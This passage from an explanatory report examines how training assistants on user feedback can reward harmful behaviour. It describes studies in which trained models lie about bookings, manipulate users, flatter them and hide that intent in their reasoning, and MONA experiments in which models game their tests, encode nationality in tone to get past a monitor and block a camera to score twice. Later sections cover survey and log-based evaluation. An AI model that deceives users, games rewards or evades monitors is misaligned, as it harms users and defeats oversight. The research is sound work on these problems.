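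Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the bad examples, yet the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying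 about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Users would soon discover a missing ticket, but they might never realise that the model had talked them out of a trip.

The researchers also had some trained models write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so someone who searched it for malicious intentions would have found few.

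Williams and colleagues published this early result in November 2024. It shows what training can do but not how often it happens, because they chose situations where they expected problematic behaviour and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which ordinary RLHF led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

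The experiments also don't support the idea that longer horizons make manipulation worse. Most of the conversations had only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. They expect this to change as methods for long conversations improve, which is plausible but untested here.

### When companies reward what users like

OpenAI provided a real example in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

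In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

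Adding a second reward can make training favor flattery even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply scores higher on the main reward alone. But if the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and predicted thumbs-up has a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, with a total of 0.69 against 0.68.

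Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It has since called this the wrong decision. The user test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause it.

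Neither account compares versions with and without the thumbs-up reward, so how much the reward contributed is unknown. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured such effects more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They used the heart emojis that people added to replies from Meta's assistant as a training signal. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. From a million examples, they built a reward model that predicts the probability that a reply gets a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on this prediction, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts.

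They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts from users | Score from the helpfulness reward model | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.1% of replies | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

The training clearly gave users more of what they reward with hearts. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users give hearts so rarely that a 28% increase means only about 280 more per million replies, but training on them changed the assistant's tone for everyone.

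The model began ending conversations itself because goodbyes were correlated with hearts in its training data. People often send a heart as they leave, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the model answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. With a weight of 0.3, it said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving.

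They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant. People whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. However, the 28% increase in the live test was a rise of only 0.028 percentage points in the overall share of replies with a heart. If hearts caused people to stay, the correlation would predict an increase of about 0.02% in the odds of staying. But hearts may not cause people to stay at all, since someone who already likes the assistant will probably both give hearts and keep using it.

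The heart model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract these low scores. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Sharma and colleagues looked for less obvious harm in the 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, all from one week of December 2025. They consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

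A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. It takes three forms:

- reality distortion, such as confirming a user's belief in a government plot against her
- value judgement distortion, such as telling her whether she is a good person when she has stopped judging this for herself
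- action distortion, such as writing every message she sends to her partner

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human labels, over 95% of its ratings were within one level.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day at a hypothetical 100 million daily conversations. The other two forms were rarer but still more common than one in 10,000. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. When Claude distorted reality, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, and less often by outright invention.

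About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This is well below the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is imperfect because someone in a crisis won't necessarily reward bad advice. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable, but this doesn't show that Claude had learned to target them, because people in difficulty also ask for different things.

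Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Training directly on these ratings could make such conversations more common.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, often because they had expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the harm.

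These ratings come only from people who chose to give them. Suppose 100 people receive flattering replies and half dislike them. If 20 of the pleased users press thumbs-up but only 5 of the others press thumbs-down, the approval rate is 80%, although opinion was evenly split. The bias could also lower the approval rate. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the useful advice and ignored the flattery. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

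It is also debatable how bad some of the flagged replies are. In one of the researchers' invented test conversations, an overwhelmed user hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., has a report due at 5 p.m. and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells him to stop and eat now. The other gives similar advice, but adds that the user knows his situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The study counts only the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but many people would find it more useful, and it is hard to see what harm it would do. High ratings for such replies may reflect a reasonable wish for a straight answer.

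Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select one. The selected replies supported disempowerment about as often as randomly chosen ones, so the reward model neither worsened the problem, as raw thumbs-up ratings might, nor reduced it.

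### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Companies usually deal with such problems by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, as Cursor did when its agent learned to write broken commands. This works only if someone can recognise the behaviour as bad. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where nobody can. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it never credits a reply with rewards that arrive later. Instead, an overseer provides the foresight by estimating in advance how useful the reply will be.

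ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person, a group of experts or another model, but must give the approval without seeing what the reply leads to. In the running example, the false claim earns a 5 in week one. An overseer who knows the claim is false adds nothing to that 5, and the 9 in week four no longer counts towards the claim's score, so the honest answer scores higher.

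MONA can still reward a good question. In the tenant's case, the rater gave the immediate letter a 4 and the question a 2. If an overseer expects the question to lead to a much better letter and adds 3 points, the question scores 5 and the letter 4. The model can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained with MONA has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control later situations or rewards. Ordinary training gives a model an incentive to control all of them. A MONA model can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action itself.

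The MONA paper compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code then passed. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

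In another task, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The data was deliberately biased so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

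The third task was a simple game in which a camera ended the round once it detected a block falling into a hole. An agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view and score twice, while a MONA agent scored once, as intended.

These experiments isolate the effect of the horizon well, but the tasks are very different from everyday conversation. The two language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

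### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. An assistant can flatter a user and get an immediate thumbs-up without planning ahead. OpenAI describes its training as scoring the model's response to a prompt, so making this process myopic would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. It also wouldn't have helped in Williams and colleagues' therapy chats, where the model replied only once. Someone would still have to rate the individual replies better.

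Limiting rewards to what an overseer can foresee also discourages good actions whose benefits the overseer misses. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat a leading Go player with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would have given that move little approval. Similarly, in Lang and colleagues' teaching experiments, training with a judge told to consider each reply's later effects produced worse teachers than training with one that compared finished conversations. The first judge's feedback was close to the approval used in MONA, and its forecasts were evidently less useful than seeing how the lesson ended.

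It is also unclear who should oversee an assistant. Users know what they want, but the assistant might distort their judgement. An outside expert is harder to mislead but may not know that the tenant wants to get out of her lease.

MONA conflicts directly with outcome-based training, because it works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's forecast with a simulated result. A second model, which didn't change during training, read each summary and made a decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The summariser again learned to pass on hidden information, conveying nationality through its tone, and the second model picked it up without having been trained to.

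They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback. CollabLLM's method of scoring a reply by its simulated continuations has much the same structure. They rank simulating results with the AI itself second from last among ways to produce approval, just above letting the AI act and observing the real outcome, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

Whether the warning applies depends on what is wrong with the reward. In the loan task, the final score was biased, so anything that improved it made the decisions less fair. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the final score was sound, and only the customer's first impression was misleading. Looking further ahead helped there, and MONA would have worked only if the overseer had known which televisions had the required feature. Developers therefore have to decide whether they trust their measure of the outcome more than someone's forecast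 of it. The measure is probably better for code with thorough tests, but the forecast may be safer for months of user satisfaction, which the assistant can influence in many ways.

This makes one of OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy look less simple. In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But if OpenAI trains directly on long-term satisfaction, it also extends the period over which the model's effects on people count toward its reward, which can reward the model for doing what the dishonest running coach did.

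Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems unless even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also describe a compromise that counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on approval after that. In the camera game, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task when the overseer's forecasts were poor.

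For an assistant, the limit could be the end of a conversation. The tenant's question would then get credit for the letter that followed, but the running coach would get none for the runner's delight three weeks later. The guarantee would be weaker than with a single step, because a model can still manipulate someone within one conversation. A tutor trained this way would get credit for what a student remembers in the exam only through an overseer's guess.

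## Choosing between asking users and inferring from records

Whatever period a reward covers, developers need to find out how the interaction went, either by asking the user or by inferring it from what she did. Companies usually have far more records of what users did than answers from them, so they have to decide when asking is worth the effort.

### Coverage, cost and ease of gaming

Few people answer emailed surveys. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed 17,420 users of GitHub Copilot and received 2,047 replies that they could match to usage records, or about 12%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI tools and got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. It paid roughly 70% of the participants an average of $200 each, almost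 $50,000 in total. Logs of the same people's work would have cost little to collect and would have included those who did not reply.

Records are also available sooner than users' answers. A company learns within seconds that a user has accepted a suggestion, and Cursor can use its users' reactions to update Composer every five hours. But a company can send a questionnaire after the user knows the result, and so learn about results that no log contains, such as the landlord's reply to the tenant.

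Answering questions interrupts people's work, which is one reason Liu and colleagues studied follow-up messages instead. A 30-second question after each of a million daily sessions would take about 8,300 hours of people's time a day. Asking after 2,000 of those sessions, chosen at random, would take about 17 hours.

Asking users and inferring from records can both mislead. Only some users reply, and their answers vary with the wording of the question, their memory and their politeness. Records include nearly everyone, but someone has to decide what each action means, and a mistake affects every session containing that action. For example, a company that treats silence as satisfaction will count users who silently gave up as satisfied.

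A model can learn to exploit either signal if training rewards it. Composer learned to write broken commands, which kept its failures out of the data, and Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye, which earned it hearts. How easy a signal is to game therefore depends more on whether training uses it than on whether people were asked. If developers ask a random sample of users a question and keep the answers out of training, the model gets no direct reward for influencing those answers. Some pressure remains if the developers always release the version with the best answers, but it is much weaker.

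### What each route can identify

| Property | What records can identify | What they also need | What asking can identify | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Whether the user followed the advice | Her answer before she saw the advice, and the right answer | What she thought beforehand and how sure she was | The right answer, and a question that comes before the advice |
| Coordination | Repeated corrections, undone work and time spent | The goal she had in mind | Whether the assistant understood her goal and left her own work alone | A check of the finished work against that goal |
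| Adaptation | Changes in speed and habits over months | Random sessions without the assistant's memory, and without the assistant | Whether she wanted to change and is glad she did | Her answer from the start, and a test of what she can do unaided |

Neither asking users nor inferring from records is enough to assess reliance unless someone also finds out the right answer. Asking has a clearer advantage for assessing coordination, because the user is often the only person who knows the goal. For example, a record of many corrections could mean that the assistant keeps misunderstanding the user, or that she enjoys trying out ideas.

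### Whether the two routes agree

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where the tools log a lot and researchers can time the work. Ziegler and colleagues asked Copilot users how far they agreed with 12 statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and averaged the answers. Of the usage measures they compared, the acceptance rate (the share of suggestions that users accepted) best predicted this average, with a correlation of 0.24. Whether accepted code was still there 30 seconds to 10 minutes later predicted it less well.

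A correlation of 0.24 means that the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in the answers. That may be enough to detect a large change across thousands of users, and Ziegler and colleagues recommend the measure only for such coarse monitoring. The correlation is far too weak for judging whether a particular programmer feels helped. At the time, Copilot ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, so the exact figure may not hold for current tools.

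How productive people feel with a model can differ from how productive they are. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both. In the study, 243 people, mostly students, had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks with one of several models or with none. People without a model averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, while those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, and rated the larger model less helpful (3.3 out of 10 against 4.2).

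Some of these differences could be chance, including the 64-second difference and the gap between 5% and 9%. But among people who used the models through chat, those with the larger model finished tasks a statistically significant 22.8% faster. Participants complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Problems like these can lead users to rate a model lower and accept fewer of its suggestions without slowing their work much.

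Persistence matched performance better. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b were more likely to remain in people's code over the next minute than those from CodeLlama-7b. Mozannar and colleagues explain that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. The two studies are consistent if acceptance and questionnaires both capture a first impression. In that case, a company learns little about whether the work went better from finding that its acceptance rates and survey results agree.

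*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared programmers' impressions with measured times. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

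The measured times also came from the programmers, who reported how long they spent on each task, so the trial doesn't show that self-reports are worthless. The programmers went wrong when they had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which they had never observed. A questionnaire is probably more reliable when it asks what happened than when it asks what difference the assistant made, which a randomised comparison can measure.

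The trial covers tools used from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and its result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) discusses a second trial, which began in August 2025. According to METR (2026), ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

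METR doesn't trust these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If people hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate AI's benefit. The first trial may have had the same problem to some extent. A participant reports in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

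The survey of 349 workers, from February to April 2026, gives much higher numbers. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people take on tasks that AI makes easy. For example, a researcher may build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but she would never have spent a week on it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

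METR (2026) also tried to infer time savings from records, using one month of Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members. This avoids asking people to imagine working without AI, but the transcripts don't cover work with other tools. The analysis also estimates people's working time from the messages they typed, and messages written by a program can look like typed ones.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), a preliminary note, gave every participant AI to avoid the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour performance of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI,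 but a company doesn't need that comparison to choose between two versions of its assistant.

### What behaviour shows and what people can explain

The strongest argument for inferring from records is that people's actions have consequences for them. A programmer who keeps bad code will have to fix it later, but she can answer a questionnaire carelessly without consequence. Records also cover ordinary work, done without an evaluation in mind. With enough users, companies can learn from records what suits a particular group. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, few of which would return enough questionnaires to train a model.

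Large collections of records can also reveal problems the user doesn't notice. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise in proportion. With agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programmer could honestly report that an agent had made her faster, even though her colleagues lost time checking its code.

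A user's action seldom shows the reason for it, and the reason can change which reply looks best. Liu and colleagues compared two answers to requests that had led to complaints. A stronger model wrote one answer from scratch and the other after being given the complaint. A reward model scored the complaint-guided answer higher in 19% of comparisons when given only the request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. These users had volunteered their reasons, but developers would have to ask someone who silently deletes a paragraph why they did it.

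People can also report regrets and values that their behaviour doesn't show. In the simulated shop, purchases that the buyers later regretted would have counted as successes in the sales records. The Spanish learner's records show that she has the assistant translate an email every week, but not whether she is content with this or disappointed that she has stopped learning.

Companies that recommend videos and social media posts have faced this problem for much longer. They have mostly trained their systems on engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and other signs of use. YouTube ranked videos largely by clicks until 2012, which rewarded misleading titles. It then switched to viewing time, because viewers who have been tricked soon leave. But people can also regret videos they spent a long time watching, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate what they had watched. It trained a model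 on their answers to predict how other viewers would have replied.

Defenders of engagement as a measure of what people want argue that people describe themselves too flatteringly. A viewer may say she wants documentaries and then choose football every evening, and a service that believed her would serve her badly. Critics reply that people often act on impulse or habit. Viewing time can't show whether a particular viewer is glad she watched, because contented and compulsive viewers both return. Asking her the next morning would help. Developers could also let her set a daily limit and see whether she keeps it, since a choice made in advance is less likely to be an impulse.

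Neither side is right about everyone. Stated satisfaction has faults too, including the inflated ratings described in the previous section. Engagement has a further problem when used to judge assistants, because more use can be a sign of worse help, as with the tenant's extra messages to assistant A.

### Judging a new version from old logs

Developers would often like to know how a new policy will perform before they expose users to it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from sessions with the old policy, using propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that a policy takes a certain action in a given situation. Each logged session gets a weight:

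weight = new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 sessions that began with similar requests. The old assistant asked a question first in 200 of them, and 140 of these succeeded. It wrote a draft immediately in the other 800, and 400 of these succeeded, so its overall success rate was 54%. The new assistant would ask first 60% of the time instead of 20%. Sessions that began with a question therefore get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and those that began with a draft get 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The estimated success rate of the new assistant is (3 × 140 + 0.5 × 400) / 1,000 = 62%.

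The old assistant may have asked questions mainly when a request was vague. For each request, developers then need the probability that it would ask a question, preferably recorded at the time. Weights based on these probabilities can't correct for anything that influenced the choice but is missing from the log. They also can't help with actions the old assistant never took, because the log has no sessions with those actions to count more heavily.

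Long conversations make the estimate very noisy. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of five turns, the session's weight is 3⁵ = 243, so a few such sessions can determine the result. The noise is worse when the actions are exact wordings of replies, since a policy may give any particular paragraph a tiny probability. Researchers therefore tend to evaluate broad choices, such as whether to ask a question or search the web.

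*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied the method to a health coach that could run code, search the web or send emails. Seven students discussed data from their wearable devices with the coach and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. Ozolcer and Bae calculated the coach's propensities from the logs, then estimated how well it would have done if it had used a tool in every reply. Their measure of success combined satisfaction, successful tool use and a small engagement score based on features such as speed and clarity.

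Always using a tool gave the highest total, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. The results looked quite different when Ozolcer and Bae divided the students by health literacy and by self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to deal with problems). The table shows the estimated change from never using tools to always using them, with satisfaction in standard deviations.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in tool and engagement score | Change in satisfaction |
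|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Students with low literacy and high self-efficacy did worse on both measures, and satisfaction fell in three of the four groups. A company that looked only at the average total would have chosen a coach that served some of its users worse.

Even the average gain depended on the researchers' decision to give satisfaction twice as much weight for students with low literacy as for the others. Without this weighting, constant tool use had a lower combined tool and engagement score (0.229 against 0.328) and slightly lower average satisfaction. With seven students in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member. The researchers also evaluated each turn separately, so they missed any effect on later turns. The study illustrates how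 an average can hide losses, but it is much too small to show which people a health coach should use tools with.

### Correcting the records with a small sample

Developers can combine the two methods by using records for every session and asking users about a small random sample. Suppose versions A and B of an assistant each have 100,000 logged sessions. A program marks a session as successful if the user kept the work and didn't complain, which serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for whether the assistant helped. For 2,000 random sessions with each version, the developers also ask the user a week later whether the work did what she needed.

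| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to the proxy | 80% | 84% |
| Checked sessions where only the proxy indicates success | 14% | 22% |
| Checked sessions where only the check indicates success | 2% | 2% |
| Average error of the proxy | 12 points too high | 20 points too high |
| Corrected success | 68% | 64% |

The correction subtracts the proxy's average error in the checked sessions from the success rate it gives for all sessions. Version B looked 4 points better before the correction but is 4 points worse after it.

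To see whether chance could explain this, the developers need the standard error. In each checked session, the proxy's error is +1, −1 or 0. The variance of the error is the share of sessions where proxy and check disagree, minus the square of the average error:

Version A: 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456

Version B: 0.24 − 0.20² = 0.2000

Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives standard errors of 0.85 and 1.00 percentage points. The proxy's success rates in the full logs also have standard errors, of 0.13 and 0.12 points, which raise the totals to 0.86 and 1.01. The standard error of the difference between the versions is √(0.86² + 1.01²), or about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

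The proxy alone would have wrongly put B ahead by 4 points, with a standard error of only 0.17. A million more sessions would have reduced the standard error without correcting the mistake.

This method, called prediction-powered inference, also needs fewer checks than using checks alone. Without the records, 2,000 checks per version would give a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference, and matching the method's 1.3 points would take about 2,550. The reduction is modest because this proxy is often wrong. If it disagreed with the check in only 5% of sessions and erred equally often in both directions, fewer than 500 checks with the proxy would give the same precision as 2,000 without it. A proxy unrelated to the truth would add noise, so refined versions of the method give a poor proxy less weight.

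The calculation assumes that the checks are correct. If the assistant gives someone the wrong tax deadline, asking her a week later may not reveal the error, so an expert would have to check the answer. Developers must also build the proxy without using the checked sessions, or it will seem more accurate on those sessions than it is on others. The standard error assumes that sessions are independent, so it will be too small if a few heavy users supply many of them.

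The assumption most likely to fail is that the checked sessions are a random sample. At the response rate in the Copilot survey, a company would have to contact about 17,000 users of each version to get 2,000 answers. Suppose version A's users are equally likely to reply whether or not they were satisfied, but 15% of B's satisfied users reply and only 10% of the others do, perhaps because some have stopped using the product. B's corrected success rate would then be about 70% instead of 64%, above A's 68%, and the standard error would not reflect this bias. Paying a smaller random sample enough that nearly everyone answers is probably better than collecting thousands of replies from volunteers.

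Developers also need new checks for each version. The proxy's error grew from 12 points for A to 20 for B, as expected if B's training had rewarded the proxy. Applying A's correction to B would give 72% and put B ahead again. A company that releases several versions a day can't run 2,000 checks on each, but it could check one version a week to see whether the error is growing.

An accurate average can still hide losses like those in the health-coaching study. A group that makes up 5% of sessions would provide only about 100 of the 2,000 checks. If the proxy's errors were as variable in that group as elsewhere, the standard error of the difference between versions would be about 6 points, so the developers could easily miss a 10-point loss. Checking 600 of the group's sessions with each version would reduce the standard error to about 2.4 points. The group would then be overrepresented among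 the checks, so the developers would have to give its sessions less weight in the overall average.
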